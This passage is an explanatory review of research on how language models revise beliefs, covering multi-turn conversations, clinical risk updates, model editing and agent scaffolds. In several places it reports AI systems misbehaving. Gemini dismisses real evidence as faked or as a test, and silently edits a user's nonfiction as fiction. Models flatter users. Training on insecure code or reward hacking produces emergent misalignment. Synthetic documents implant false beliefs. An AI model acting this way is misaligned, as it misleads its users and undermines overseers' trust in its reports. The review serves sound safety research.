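Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with newer models. (They are a different group from the one behind the threshold game.) On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the instruction lowered the average score by these amounts:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
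| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Comparing Luna's 13.7-point loss with the 2025 figures would be misleading, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment but fewer in the new one. Within the new experiment, Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. But Luna, released in 2026, still did substantially worse when it received the same information gradually. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have disadvantaged models that benefit from long reasoning. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can retrieve documents.

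Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies had caused the drop in scores. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the instruction had lowered scores by about 19 points on average, so removing the earlier replies recovered roughly 15% of the loss.

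This is less than one would expect if early commitment were the only factor, but the average combines large effects in opposite directions. Among the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. It raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software tools and lowered them by 13.3 points on code. Earlier replies may contain useful work as well as false assumptions. Their length doesn't seem to matter, because filler text as long as the original replies had almost exactly the same effect as the single word.

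Li and colleagues also looked for the reply where each conversation went wrong. In 237 conversations that had ended badly, they replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result, and in two-thirds of those, more than one did. How close the replaced reply was to the end made almost no difference. Some of these improvements must be luck, because the researchers selected conversations that had gone badly and made about six edits in each. When they repeated 60 of the most effective edits two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

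The two experiments suggest that models can hold on to an early answer and, separately, can fail to combine facts that arrive in different messages. Repeating the facts in the final message helps with the second problem even if the early answer is still in the conversation, and it recovered about half of the drop in GPT-4o's score. The drop in scores therefore overstates how often a model stays committed to a mistaken framing.

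### Clinical judgement as a patient changes

In medicine, new evidence keeps arriving while a patient is in care, and a judgement that was right when it was made can be wrong six hours later. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom eventually needed a ventilator. At up to four points during each patient's first day, a language model received the patient's measurements and estimated the probability of the patient going on a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

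In one experiment, researchers kept Qwen3-8B's earlier assessment fixed and changed the new breathing measurements. The model responded sensibly in several ways. It almost always raised its estimate when the measurements got worse, and lowered it in 87% to 92% of cases when they improved. Larger changes in the measurements produced larger changes in the estimate. The estimate did not move when the new information was neutral, and it stayed the same 97% of the time when the new information only repeated what the model already had.

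| Change in the measurements | Average change if worse (percentage points) | Average change if better (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

As the table shows, the model raised its estimates more after bad news than it lowered them after good news. Part of the difference could be arithmetic, because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change in the estimate by the largest change possible in that direction. The imbalance then reversed slightly for subtle changes in the evidence but remained for moderate and strong ones. They conclude that such a model may be slow to give up a high estimate when a patient recovers. This is a reasonable concern, but changes of equal size in a measurement are not necessarily equally strong evidence. A sudden fall in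 blood oxygen might be stronger evidence about the next 24 hours than a rise of the same size.

In the second experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the earlier judgement by keeping the measurements the same and changing only the risk that the model had supposedly estimated last time. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. When they repeated the test for a different event, the start of drugs that support blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

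A reasoner should normally use its earlier estimate as a starting probability. Here, though, the model also received a summary of measurements from the preceding 24 hours, which covered the patient's whole stay in intensive care up to that point. The earlier estimate could therefore add very little to the summary, and a model that combines the two counts much of the same evidence twice.

This also happened when the earlier estimates were the model's own. Including the previous assessment made 46% of the later estimates less accurate, and 30% of them more accurate, than estimates based on the measurements alone. Zeng and Zhang found more harm than benefit in all eight models they tested (4 to 32 billion parameters), but the average error grew by only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

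The models predicted poorly, which limits what these results can show about clinical practice. Given one case that soon led to a ventilator and one that did not, Qwen3-8B without its earlier assessment would assign the higher risk to the correct case only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its mean squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A system that predicted well might handle its earlier estimates differently. The models tested were also all much smaller than the leading ones.

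The task also never required a model to give up a diagnosis. A doctor who thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia can spend all day revising the estimated risk that the patient will need a ventilator without asking whether the cause is a blood clot in the lungs. The models had to follow a change that the existing explanation could absorb, which is one of the four readings of an anomaly. They might do this well and still miss that the explanation is wrong.

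*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, which makes it closer to an ordinary consultation. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But the follow-up questions may have been harder. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task in both settings.

### The model that disputed the date

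The clearest examples of a mistaken framing come from users' accounts of individual conversations, mostly with Google's Gemini models. A language model is trained on text collected up to some point and has no clock, so it can get today's date only from its input. Some Gemini models received evidence of the date and explained it away.

A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes an early case. The model noticed dates from 2025 in the user's material and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologized for a complete error but then wrote that April 2025 was only about a year away.

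The best-known case involved Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. When Karpathy showed the model articles and images from 2025, it replied that he had generated them with AI to trick it, and cited small details in the thumbnails of image search results as proof. He then noticed that he had not turned on the model's search tool. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), once the model could search, it checked the headlines, accepted that it was 2025 and apologized for doubting him.

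Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If those instructions implied an earlier date, the model had some reason to trust them over a stranger's screenshots. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports a case where the system prompt gave the correct date. Gemini 3 Pro still treated her nonfiction as a story set in an imagined 2025, and took the date in the prompt as part of the fiction. It returned its edits without mentioning any of this. Blair found out only because Google displays a summary of the model's reasoning.

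Access to search did not always correct a model's picture of the situation. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, gives examples in which the model found real news and then described it in its reasoning as satire, a simulation or a test. Asked who led the US Department of War, it gave the right name but took its sources' descriptions of a second Trump term as a sign of an alternate reality.

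| Case | Evidence against the framing | Patch | What ended the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and the user's dates | Dates in 2025 | The computer's clock is wrong | The model apologized when questioned, but still put April 2025 in the future |
| Gemini 3 and Karpathy | Articles, images and search results he supplied | He faked them with AI | Search results the model found itself |
| Gemini 3 Pro and the newsletter | The date in its instructions and the newsletter's contents | Both belong to a fictional scenario | Nothing; it edited the newsletter as fiction |
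| Gemini 3 Pro with search | News it had found itself | The results are simulated or satirical | Usually nothing, though its answers were reasonable |

These anecdotes do not show how common the error is, because people share strange conversations more readily than ordinary ones. The summaries of the model's reasoning may also be inaccurate. But the cases share a structure, and Bayes' theorem helps explain why more evidence had so little effect.

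### Why more evidence did not help

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.99 that the year is 2024 and 0.01 that it is 2025. If it is 2025, a user can easily produce an article from that year. If it is 2024, the user would have to fake one, and the model assigns a probability of 5% to that. The first article multiplies the odds on 2025 by 20, which raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.17. The next ten articles don't raise it further, because a user who faked the first would fake the others too. The assumption that the user is faking explains all eleven articles, just as one fault in the logs could explain all three anomalies on the website.

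A search result can break this limit because the user does not control it. If the model assigns only a 1 in 1,000 chance to both the user's articles and the search results being fake in 2024, the probability that the year is 2025 rises to 0.91. This fits what happened to Karpathy. But suppose the model instead assigns a 5% chance to its whole environment being simulated. Search results would then be part of the simulation too, and the probability would stay at 0.17 however many there were, just as more evidence fails to dislodge a conspiracy theory.

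An AI system's suspicion that it is being tested is especially hard to refute because a good test looks real. During a casual coding task, Blair asked Gemini 3 Pro for the probability that it was in an evaluation, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. She suspects that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it learned to expect them everywhere, which would explain a high starting probability that it is being tested.

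The more basic mistake about the date is the starting probability of 0.99. Developers take months to turn the collected text into a released model, and people then use the model for months or years, so almost all of its conversations with users take place after its training text ends. A model that took this into account would expect the date to be later than anything it had read about. It would hardly need Karpathy's articles, and its suspicion of them would do little harm. If it started with a probability of 0.99 for 2025, and assumed the same 5% chance of a fake, it would be almost certain of the right year after a single article.

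The error seems mostly harmless when the model only answers questions. It can treat the news as hypothetical and still report it correctly, though it wastes some reasoning. The error is more dangerous in a system that acts. If the website assistant mistook the company's real servers for part of an exercise, it might delete customer data it would otherwise have protected, and it could interpret any warning as part of the exercise too.

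### Giving way too easily

Contrary evidence can be false, and some users try to mislead AI systems. An attacker might tell the website assistant that it is working on a test copy to get it to switch off the login checks. An assistant that accepted every correction to its view of the situation would be easy to exploit. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Google had made the model suspicious while trying to protect it from such attacks. The post contains no evidence of this, but training a model to distrust unusual claims about its situation could plausibly have that side effect.

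The opposite failure is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not there is reason to. A user who repeats a claim more firmly usually provides little evidence for it, because people who are wrong also repeat themselves. If they do so as often as people who are right, the repetition has a Bayes factor of 1 and the model should not change its belief. The model should keep a sound framing for the same reason it should keep any well-supported belief.

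A model can also agree with a correction without revising its explanation. Gemini 2.5 told the user that they were absolutely right, but its next sentence relied on the old framing. A test that counted apologies would have recorded this as a successful correction. The same model can also be both stubborn and sycophantic. The main complaint in the review of Gemini 3 Pro that quotes Karpathy is that the model reverses itself and flatters its users too readily.

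To distinguish revision from mere compliance, a test has to compare what a system does when it receives evidence with what it does when it receives only pressure. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose a score for this:

Evidence Sensitivity Index = (share of conversations with new evidence in which the estimate changes) − (share of conversations without new evidence in which it changes)

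Suppose the website assistant changes its diagnosis in 80% of cases when an engineer shows it a new log and in 60% when a manager merely insists. Its score is the difference, 0.2. An assistant that always changes its diagnosis or never does would score 0. The score measures only whether a system changes its estimate at the right times, so we need a separate measure of whether the new estimate is correct.

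*BeliefShift* instead uses the score to measure how well models track a user's beliefs. It contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 conversations, some written by people and others generated by a language model. In some conversations, the user's view changes because of new evidence. In others, the user receives no evidence, but the conversation could mislead a model into inferring a change. The tested model reads a conversation and estimates the user's views. With access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58, GPT-4o 0.42, and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

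Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following a user's real changes of mind and resisting drift, meaning changes that no evidence supports. GPT-4o was the best at following real changes but nearly the worst at resisting drift. Among the other six models, those that did better at one generally did better at the other, so the evidence for a trade-off comes largely from GPT-4o. The drift score is also doubtful. It compares the direction of the model's change with that of the user's, in conversations where the user's view is supposed to stay the same. If the user's view doesn't change at all, the formula gives every model a perfect score. The models also only estimated users' views from transcripts, so the results do not show that they would push a real user towards an opinion, as the researchers suggest, or abandon their own under pressure.

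Zeng and Zhang's clinical experiments test more directly whether distrusting an earlier judgement is enough. When they warned Qwen3-8B that its previous assessment might be wrong or out of date, its new estimates moved away from the old ones by an average of 1.3 percentage points, but the average error increased by 0.4 points. They also tried a rule that let the previous assessment change the estimate only if the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction as that change. Among the affected estimates, the share that became less accurate fell from about 60% to 47%. But the rule let the earlier assessment count in only 5.6% of cases, and the estimates were on average no more accurate than if the model had never seen it.

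## Does changing one belief change what depends on it?

Once the website assistant accepts that the login service is at fault, it still has to update its plans to match. Without a truth maintenance system to do this automatically, it might order the extra servers anyway.

The assistant's diagnosis and plan are in its prompt. Other beliefs, such as the boiling point of water, are in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can change these by editing the weights directly or by training the model further. Whether a belief is changed in the prompt, by editing or by further training, the beliefs that depend on it may not change with it. After further training, the more surprising failure is that a change spreads too far.

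### Changing a premise in the prompt

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests whether models revise conclusions correctly when the premises change, using problems built from two existing logic datasets. A model reads some premises and answers whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The test then makes one change to the premises, and the model answers again. For example, "server A is new" follows from "every server in rack 3 is new" and "server A is in rack 3", but becomes uncertain if the second premise is removed. Other changes add support for the conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, or add something irrelevant, in which case the answer should stay the same.

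| Model | Problems | Correct before the change | Correct after the change | Kept a correct answer that had become wrong | Answered "uncertain" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 20 correct answers to 14. All four models are tiny by current standards, and none could reason in writing, because Dhanda only compared the probabilities they gave to the three possible answers. We can therefore infer little about today's leading systems from these results.

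Qwen3-1.7B was right whenever the new premise supported the conclusion, and wrong whenever the change removed support or defeated the conclusion. Dhanda infers that models respond to new support more easily than they detect that an old conclusion has lost its support. Part of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen3-1.7B never answered "uncertain" after a change, and "uncertain" is the correct answer when support disappears. It would have failed those problems even if its first answer had no influence on the second. Testing the model on only the revised premises, in a new prompt, would show how much of the failure comes from keeping the earlier answer.

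An earlier benchmark, Belief-R (Wilie and colleagues, 2024), highlighted the tension between adapting to new evidence and keeping conclusions stable. *DeltaLogic* makes smaller changes, so the correct second answer is easier to establish.

### Correcting an earlier observation

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models on 474 games in which a model questions a program to discover something hidden. In a simple example, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. To test revision, the program gives a false reply to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The model should drop whatever it inferred from the false reply and keep the rest.

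| Model | Normal games solved | Solved with a corrected reply | Points lost | Points lost when irrelevant text was added instead | Average turns in normal games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 57.6% | 16.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% | 12.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% | 7.7 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 13.6 |

Every model did worse after a correction. Irrelevant text lowered scores less, so distraction explains only part of the loss. Scores rose slightly when a new game began with the previous one still in the conversation, so old material alone was not enough to cause the problem.

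Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when evidence changes. Another possible cause is that some models answered before they received the correction. In the published procedure, the correction seems to arrive only with the reply to a further question, so a model that submitted its answer straight after the false reply would fail without seeing it. This could easily happen in the number game, where two questions are enough to find the answer. The table's last column fits this explanation, because the models that usually finished in the fewest turns lost the most. But with only four models, that pattern may be chance, or it may arise because quick models draw more conclusions from each reply. Counting only the games in which the model received the correction would separate these possibilities.

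The same benchmark tests whether models can tell which observations their conclusions depend on. The researchers gave a model every observation it could have requested, asked it to solve the game, and then asked which observations it could have done without. They removed those observations and had the model solve the game again. GPT-5.4 judged 76% of the observations unnecessary, and its success rate fell from 54.8% to 37.9% without them. Gemini-3.1-pro judged 83% unnecessary, and its success rate fell from 70.8% to 48.9%.

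A model that misjudges which evidence its answer needs will probably also misjudge which conclusions to withdraw when that evidence changes. But asking a model which observations its answer could do without can be misleading, because two observations may each be dispensable only as long as the other remains. The model could be right about each observation it lists and still lose the answer when researchers remove them all together.

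### Editing a stored fact

Model editing changes a fact in a model's weights without retraining the model. Many editing methods treat part of the network as a memory. A table of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which represents the subject of a sentence, into another list, Wk, which represents what the model has stored about that subject. Suppose a researcher wants the model to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method finds the input k* for the baking temperature of cakes, chooses an output v* that makes the model say 450°F, and looks for the smallest change to W that produces it. In the simplest version, the new table is

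W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

For any other input k, the output then changes by

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀk) / (k*ᵀk*)

The last fraction measures how much k overlaps with k*. It is 1 for the edited input and 0 for an input with no overlap. If a question about safety in bakery kitchens has an overlap of 0.05, it receives 5% of the change, although hotter ovens ought to affect the answer. The edit spreads to whatever the network represents similarly, which may have little to do with what follows logically from the new fact. More advanced methods also require the outputs for many other facts to stay the same, which protects unrelated knowledge but doesn't update the consequences of the new fact.

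Like an edit that changes a model's weights as little as possible, AGM theory recommends a minimal change, but it also requires the revised set of beliefs to contain everything that follows from it. The weight edit doesn't have to meet that requirement.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied 24 false facts and tested an advanced editing method, AlphaEdit, on Llama 3.3 70B. They broke each fact's background story into single-sentence edits. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent set of beliefs around it.

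*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Peter Hase and colleagues, argues that researchers should judge an edited model against a rational Bayesian agent, which would adjust its confidence in every related claim by the right amount. A good test would therefore check whether the model repeats the new sentence, and also whether its edited beliefs are logically coherent, apply to new cases and are held with appropriate confidence.

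Often, though, nobody can say which other beliefs should change. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to believe gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model could then believe that the year has a different length, or that something else keeps the year as it is. Either belief would restore consistency, as Quine's account of belief would predict. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model is enough like a rational agent for the standard to apply. It may be more like a database, where changing one entry need not affect any other, or like a simulator of many agents with different beliefs.

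### Do models protect their most general beliefs?

In Quine's view, people who meet a surprising observation would sooner give up a claim about the particular circumstances than a general truth that many other beliefs depend on. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They used GPT-3.5 to help write 1,709 observations that each conflict with a general scientific fact. In one, someone sees a young amphibian on land, which conflicts with the fact that young amphibians live in water.

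They then posed the conflict in two ways. In one, they asked whether the better explanation was that young amphibians do not live in water or that some special circumstance, such as food on land, accounted for the sighting. In the other, they asked whether to revise the general fact or a claim that no such circumstance existed. A model that fits Quine's picture would keep the general fact both times.

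| Model | Protected the general fact when explaining | Protected it when revising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.7% | 23.2% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% |

Kim and Thorne conclude that the models follow Quine's picture only in part. Their results seem to support the stronger conclusion that neither column measures a stable entrenchment ranking, because a model with such a ranking would not change its answer so much depending on how someone asked. The wording may explain both results. "Young amphibians do not live in water" is a poor explanation because it generalizes from one animal, and the revision question asked models to give up a denial ("there are no unusual predators") that nobody had made. People were less affected by the wording. All five who answered the first version protected the general fact more than half the time,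 as did three of the five who answered the second.

In another experiment, Kim and Thorne trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences that explicitly denied facts it had learned. The model lost general scientific facts about as readily as particular ones. Training it on observations that conflicted with the general facts, without explicitly denying them, left those facts in place.

### Implanting a fact with documents

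Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To measure "belief depth", they tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps asserting it when challenged, and represents it internally in a similar way to facts it had already learned.

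A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F stayed consistent with that belief when it wrote software for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually kept an implanted fact even after a warning that their training had included something false, or after four rounds of argument with another model. A model given the fact only in its prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

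Some of this success may not be propagation. Each set of documents started from a long description of a world where the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the training could teach those implications directly. Remote effects are harder to explain this way. For example, training a model on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

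The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The old belief had survived alongside the new one, and the model used one or the other depending on how the question was asked. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on implanted beliefs, and the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

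Training a model separately for each fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a special field of its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Training on 10,000 facts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on simple questions about other facts from 0.09 to 0.86. But when a user repeatedly objected, this model gave up the fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

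The models trained on one false fact instead became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the test's fictional Ondari River. Training on that fact had weakened a more general ability that had no logical connection with it.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, studied this kind of spread in a simpler setting. They trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to label even numbers "positive" but left multiples of 4 out of the examples. The models generally extended the rule to those numbers. Park and Choi then taught the models that multiples of 4 are "negative", while repeating examples of the earlier rules. A learner should record this exception and keep the rest of the rule.

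Most models learned the exception but began to mislabel other even numbers. Accuracy fell less for multiples of 5, whose correct label was still "positive", so a general drift towards "negative" cannot be the whole cause. The same pattern appeared when the exception was given through examples in the prompt. Park and Choi suggest that the models handle all even numbers with a shared internal component, so a change to it affects them all. They have not located such a component, but the formula for editing weights also implies that inputs the network represents similarly tend to change together, whether or not they should.

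Emergent misalignment is a much more dramatic case. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to code, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. This could be seen as whole-explanation revision, in which the model replaces its picture of itself as a helpful assistant and then acts on everything the new picture implies.

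Bayes' theorem shows how that could work. Suppose a model initially treats a malicious character as a million times less likely than a helpful one to be the author of its answers, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to write each insecure program. Six such programs make the two equally likely, and nine make the malicious character 1,000 times as likely as the helpful one. Since a malicious character would also give dangerous medical advice, the change would spread. But a third character, who is helpful except when writing code, fits the training data just as well as the malicious one and implies no change elsewhere. Whether the change spreads would therefore depend on which of these two was more probable to begin with.

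### Is the change a revised explanation?

Measurements inside the models give this account some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", and finds that strengthening it increases misalignment and weakening it reduces misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), adjusting single patterns of this kind produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in normal models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents for text related to these patterns repeatedly turned up stories about villains. So models have representations of harmful characters that can affect many kinds of answers, but these results don't establish that training activates them because they best explain the examples.

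Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful training switches a model completely to an evil persona. They took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and, before the harmful training, measured how far each was from the training data in the model's internal representations. They then trained the models and scored their answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to act out a persona showed no such trend. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the share of misaligned answers.

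A model that had adopted a new picture of itself should behave differently wherever that picture has implications, even on questions unlike its training data. A change that fades gradually as questions become less similar to that data looks more like the spread of an edit. The evidence is not decisive, because for three of the four main training sets, the more similar questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. The insecure-code set did not have this problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the models adopted a new picture of themselves. Its misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in response length, which should be irrelevant to a reasoner choosing between explanations.

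A better test is to give the model an innocent explanation of the training data. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, can also become broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that such exploits are acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that this prevented the broader misalignment. The Bayesian account predicts this result, because an assistant with permission to exploit the scoring need not be malicious. However, the instruction may also work by making the training situation less similar to ordinary use. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the effects of training under an instruction spread more widely when researchers first bring the model's internal state under that instruction closer to its default.

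Jose and Stastny also tried to implant the innocent explanation at an earlier stage of training, by including documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking and approved more of their own exploits, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to reward hack. They found that such documents can predictably steer later training when they add a new association, but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and misalignment. This counts against calling the change a revised explanation, at least at the scales they tested, because a reasoner that really considered the exploits acceptable would have had no reason to infer from them that it was malicious.

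## What helps a system revise at the right level?

Researchers have tried to improve revision by training the language model itself or by building a scaffold, which is software around the model that manages its prompts, tools and records. Either approach usually helps with only some of the four steps (registering an anomaly, attributing it to a cause, deciding to revise, and propagating the change), so success at one step is weak evidence of success at the others.

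### Registering: a written record of hypotheses

An agent that keeps its hypotheses only in its running text can lose track of an anomaly, or return to its original confidence after each anomaly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent log, with a checkable prediction and its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation, it must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted if it is 0.2 or below. It can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one.

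Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a simulation program favours in a family of compounds, and why. They compared it with an agent that worked from a plan but otherwise had the same tools, with three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. However, the design of the comparison favours the protocol. Under the protocol, any attached evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as an update. The planning agent had no tool for attaching evidence, so a language model had to identify any updates from its prose. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' final answers.

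The log contains real revisions. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered it to 0.14 after testing, proposed a refined version at 0.58 and then lowered that to 0.18. But "supported" was the most common final state on all three questions, and every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have severely tested the hypotheses it rated most likely.

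The merged hypotheses give some reason to suspect the second. They started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. A hypothesis that combines all its parents' claims cannot be more probable than the least probable parent, and with four independent parents at 0.9, its probability would be only 0.66. A merged hypothesis can be more probable than this if it applies each parent only to the cases where that parent worked. The final rules have this form, and one consists of a default structure and several kinds of exception. Such a rule could be a good explanation or a series of patches. The agent checked its final rules on compounds it had not yet examined, which is the kind of test Lakatos recommended. Checking a simpler rule on the same compounds would show whether the exceptions improve the predictions.

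The protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but a complete record doesn't show that the agent revised its beliefs well. The log would help the website assistant by preserving each drop in the probability of overload, which the assistant could mark as refuted once it reached 0.12. But the thresholds apply only to hypotheses that someone has entered, so the assistant could also mark the login fault as supported, at 0.88, even though the recommendation server is the real cause.

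### Attributing: explanations that a program can run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, have an agent write each explanation as a structural causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and gives an equation for each effect. The model can include hidden variables that nobody has measured. The agent keeps about six rival models and repeats a cycle:

1. It chooses the experiment on which the rivals' predictions differ most, and records each prediction before running the experiment.
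2. It compares the predictions with the result and describes what each model gets wrong.
3. It revises the models, changing numbers and equations where that is enough and adding or removing causes only when the evidence calls for it.
4. It recalculates what each revised model predicts for all earlier experiments, and discards those that no longer fit.

The last step prevents the agent from accommodating the newest anomaly at the expense of older evidence.

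The main test used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. In one, the pattern of errors helped the agent find the part of its explanation that was wrong. The agent first proposed a force that weakens in proportion to distance. The predicted force was too strong at intermediate distances, so the agent added a factor that weakens it further. The remaining errors were at short distances, so the agent changed how the equation handles short distances.

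Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well GPT-5.5 explained the laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1 |
| Free rewriting instead of targeted changes | 70.7 |
| One model instead of six | 63.3 |
| Ordinary agent without EvoSCM | 51.6 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.2 |
| Random experiments | 47.5 |

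Preferring small changes adds only about four points. Being able to run the explanation adds far more, and an agent that followed the same cycle with hypotheses written in prose did no better than the ordinary agent. Random experiments are a harsh comparison, because even the ordinary agent chooses its experiments with some care.

The full EvoSCM method solved 14 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts, and the ordinary agent solved 6. EvoSCM failed all five times in the other eight worlds, so repeating the cycle does not guarantee finding the right law. All the tests were simulations, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real observations are noisy and real experiments costly. Still, unlike an agent that only reweighs a fixed list, an agent that can add a hidden cause to its model can introduce something like the recommendation server.

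### Deciding: training a system to act on its evidence

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, proposes that an agent should revise its model of the world when its predictions fail systematically and no new plan within that model fixes the problem. This is sensible, but a system can recognize that the condition is met and still not revise its model.

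*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar failure, in which agents answer before they have enough evidence. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. If an agent lifts two cups and finds nothing, the object must be under one of the other two. Models often wrote that both remaining cups were possible and then guessed. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what earns a reward, so it can encourage this guessing if the reward depends only on the final answer, because half of these guesses are right. The researchers instead used the simulator to calculate which answers the evidence still allowed, and penalized any guess made while more than one remained, even if the guess was correct.

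When the evidence was insufficient and the model's own notes still listed several answers, the trained models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns, and the untrained ones on 3% to 68%. But the trained models' notes were not consistently more accurate, and neither were their answers when the amount of evidence was the same. Training had mainly improved the models' decisions about when to answer. The simulator also had a complete list of possible answers, so the models were not tested on cases where the right one was missing.

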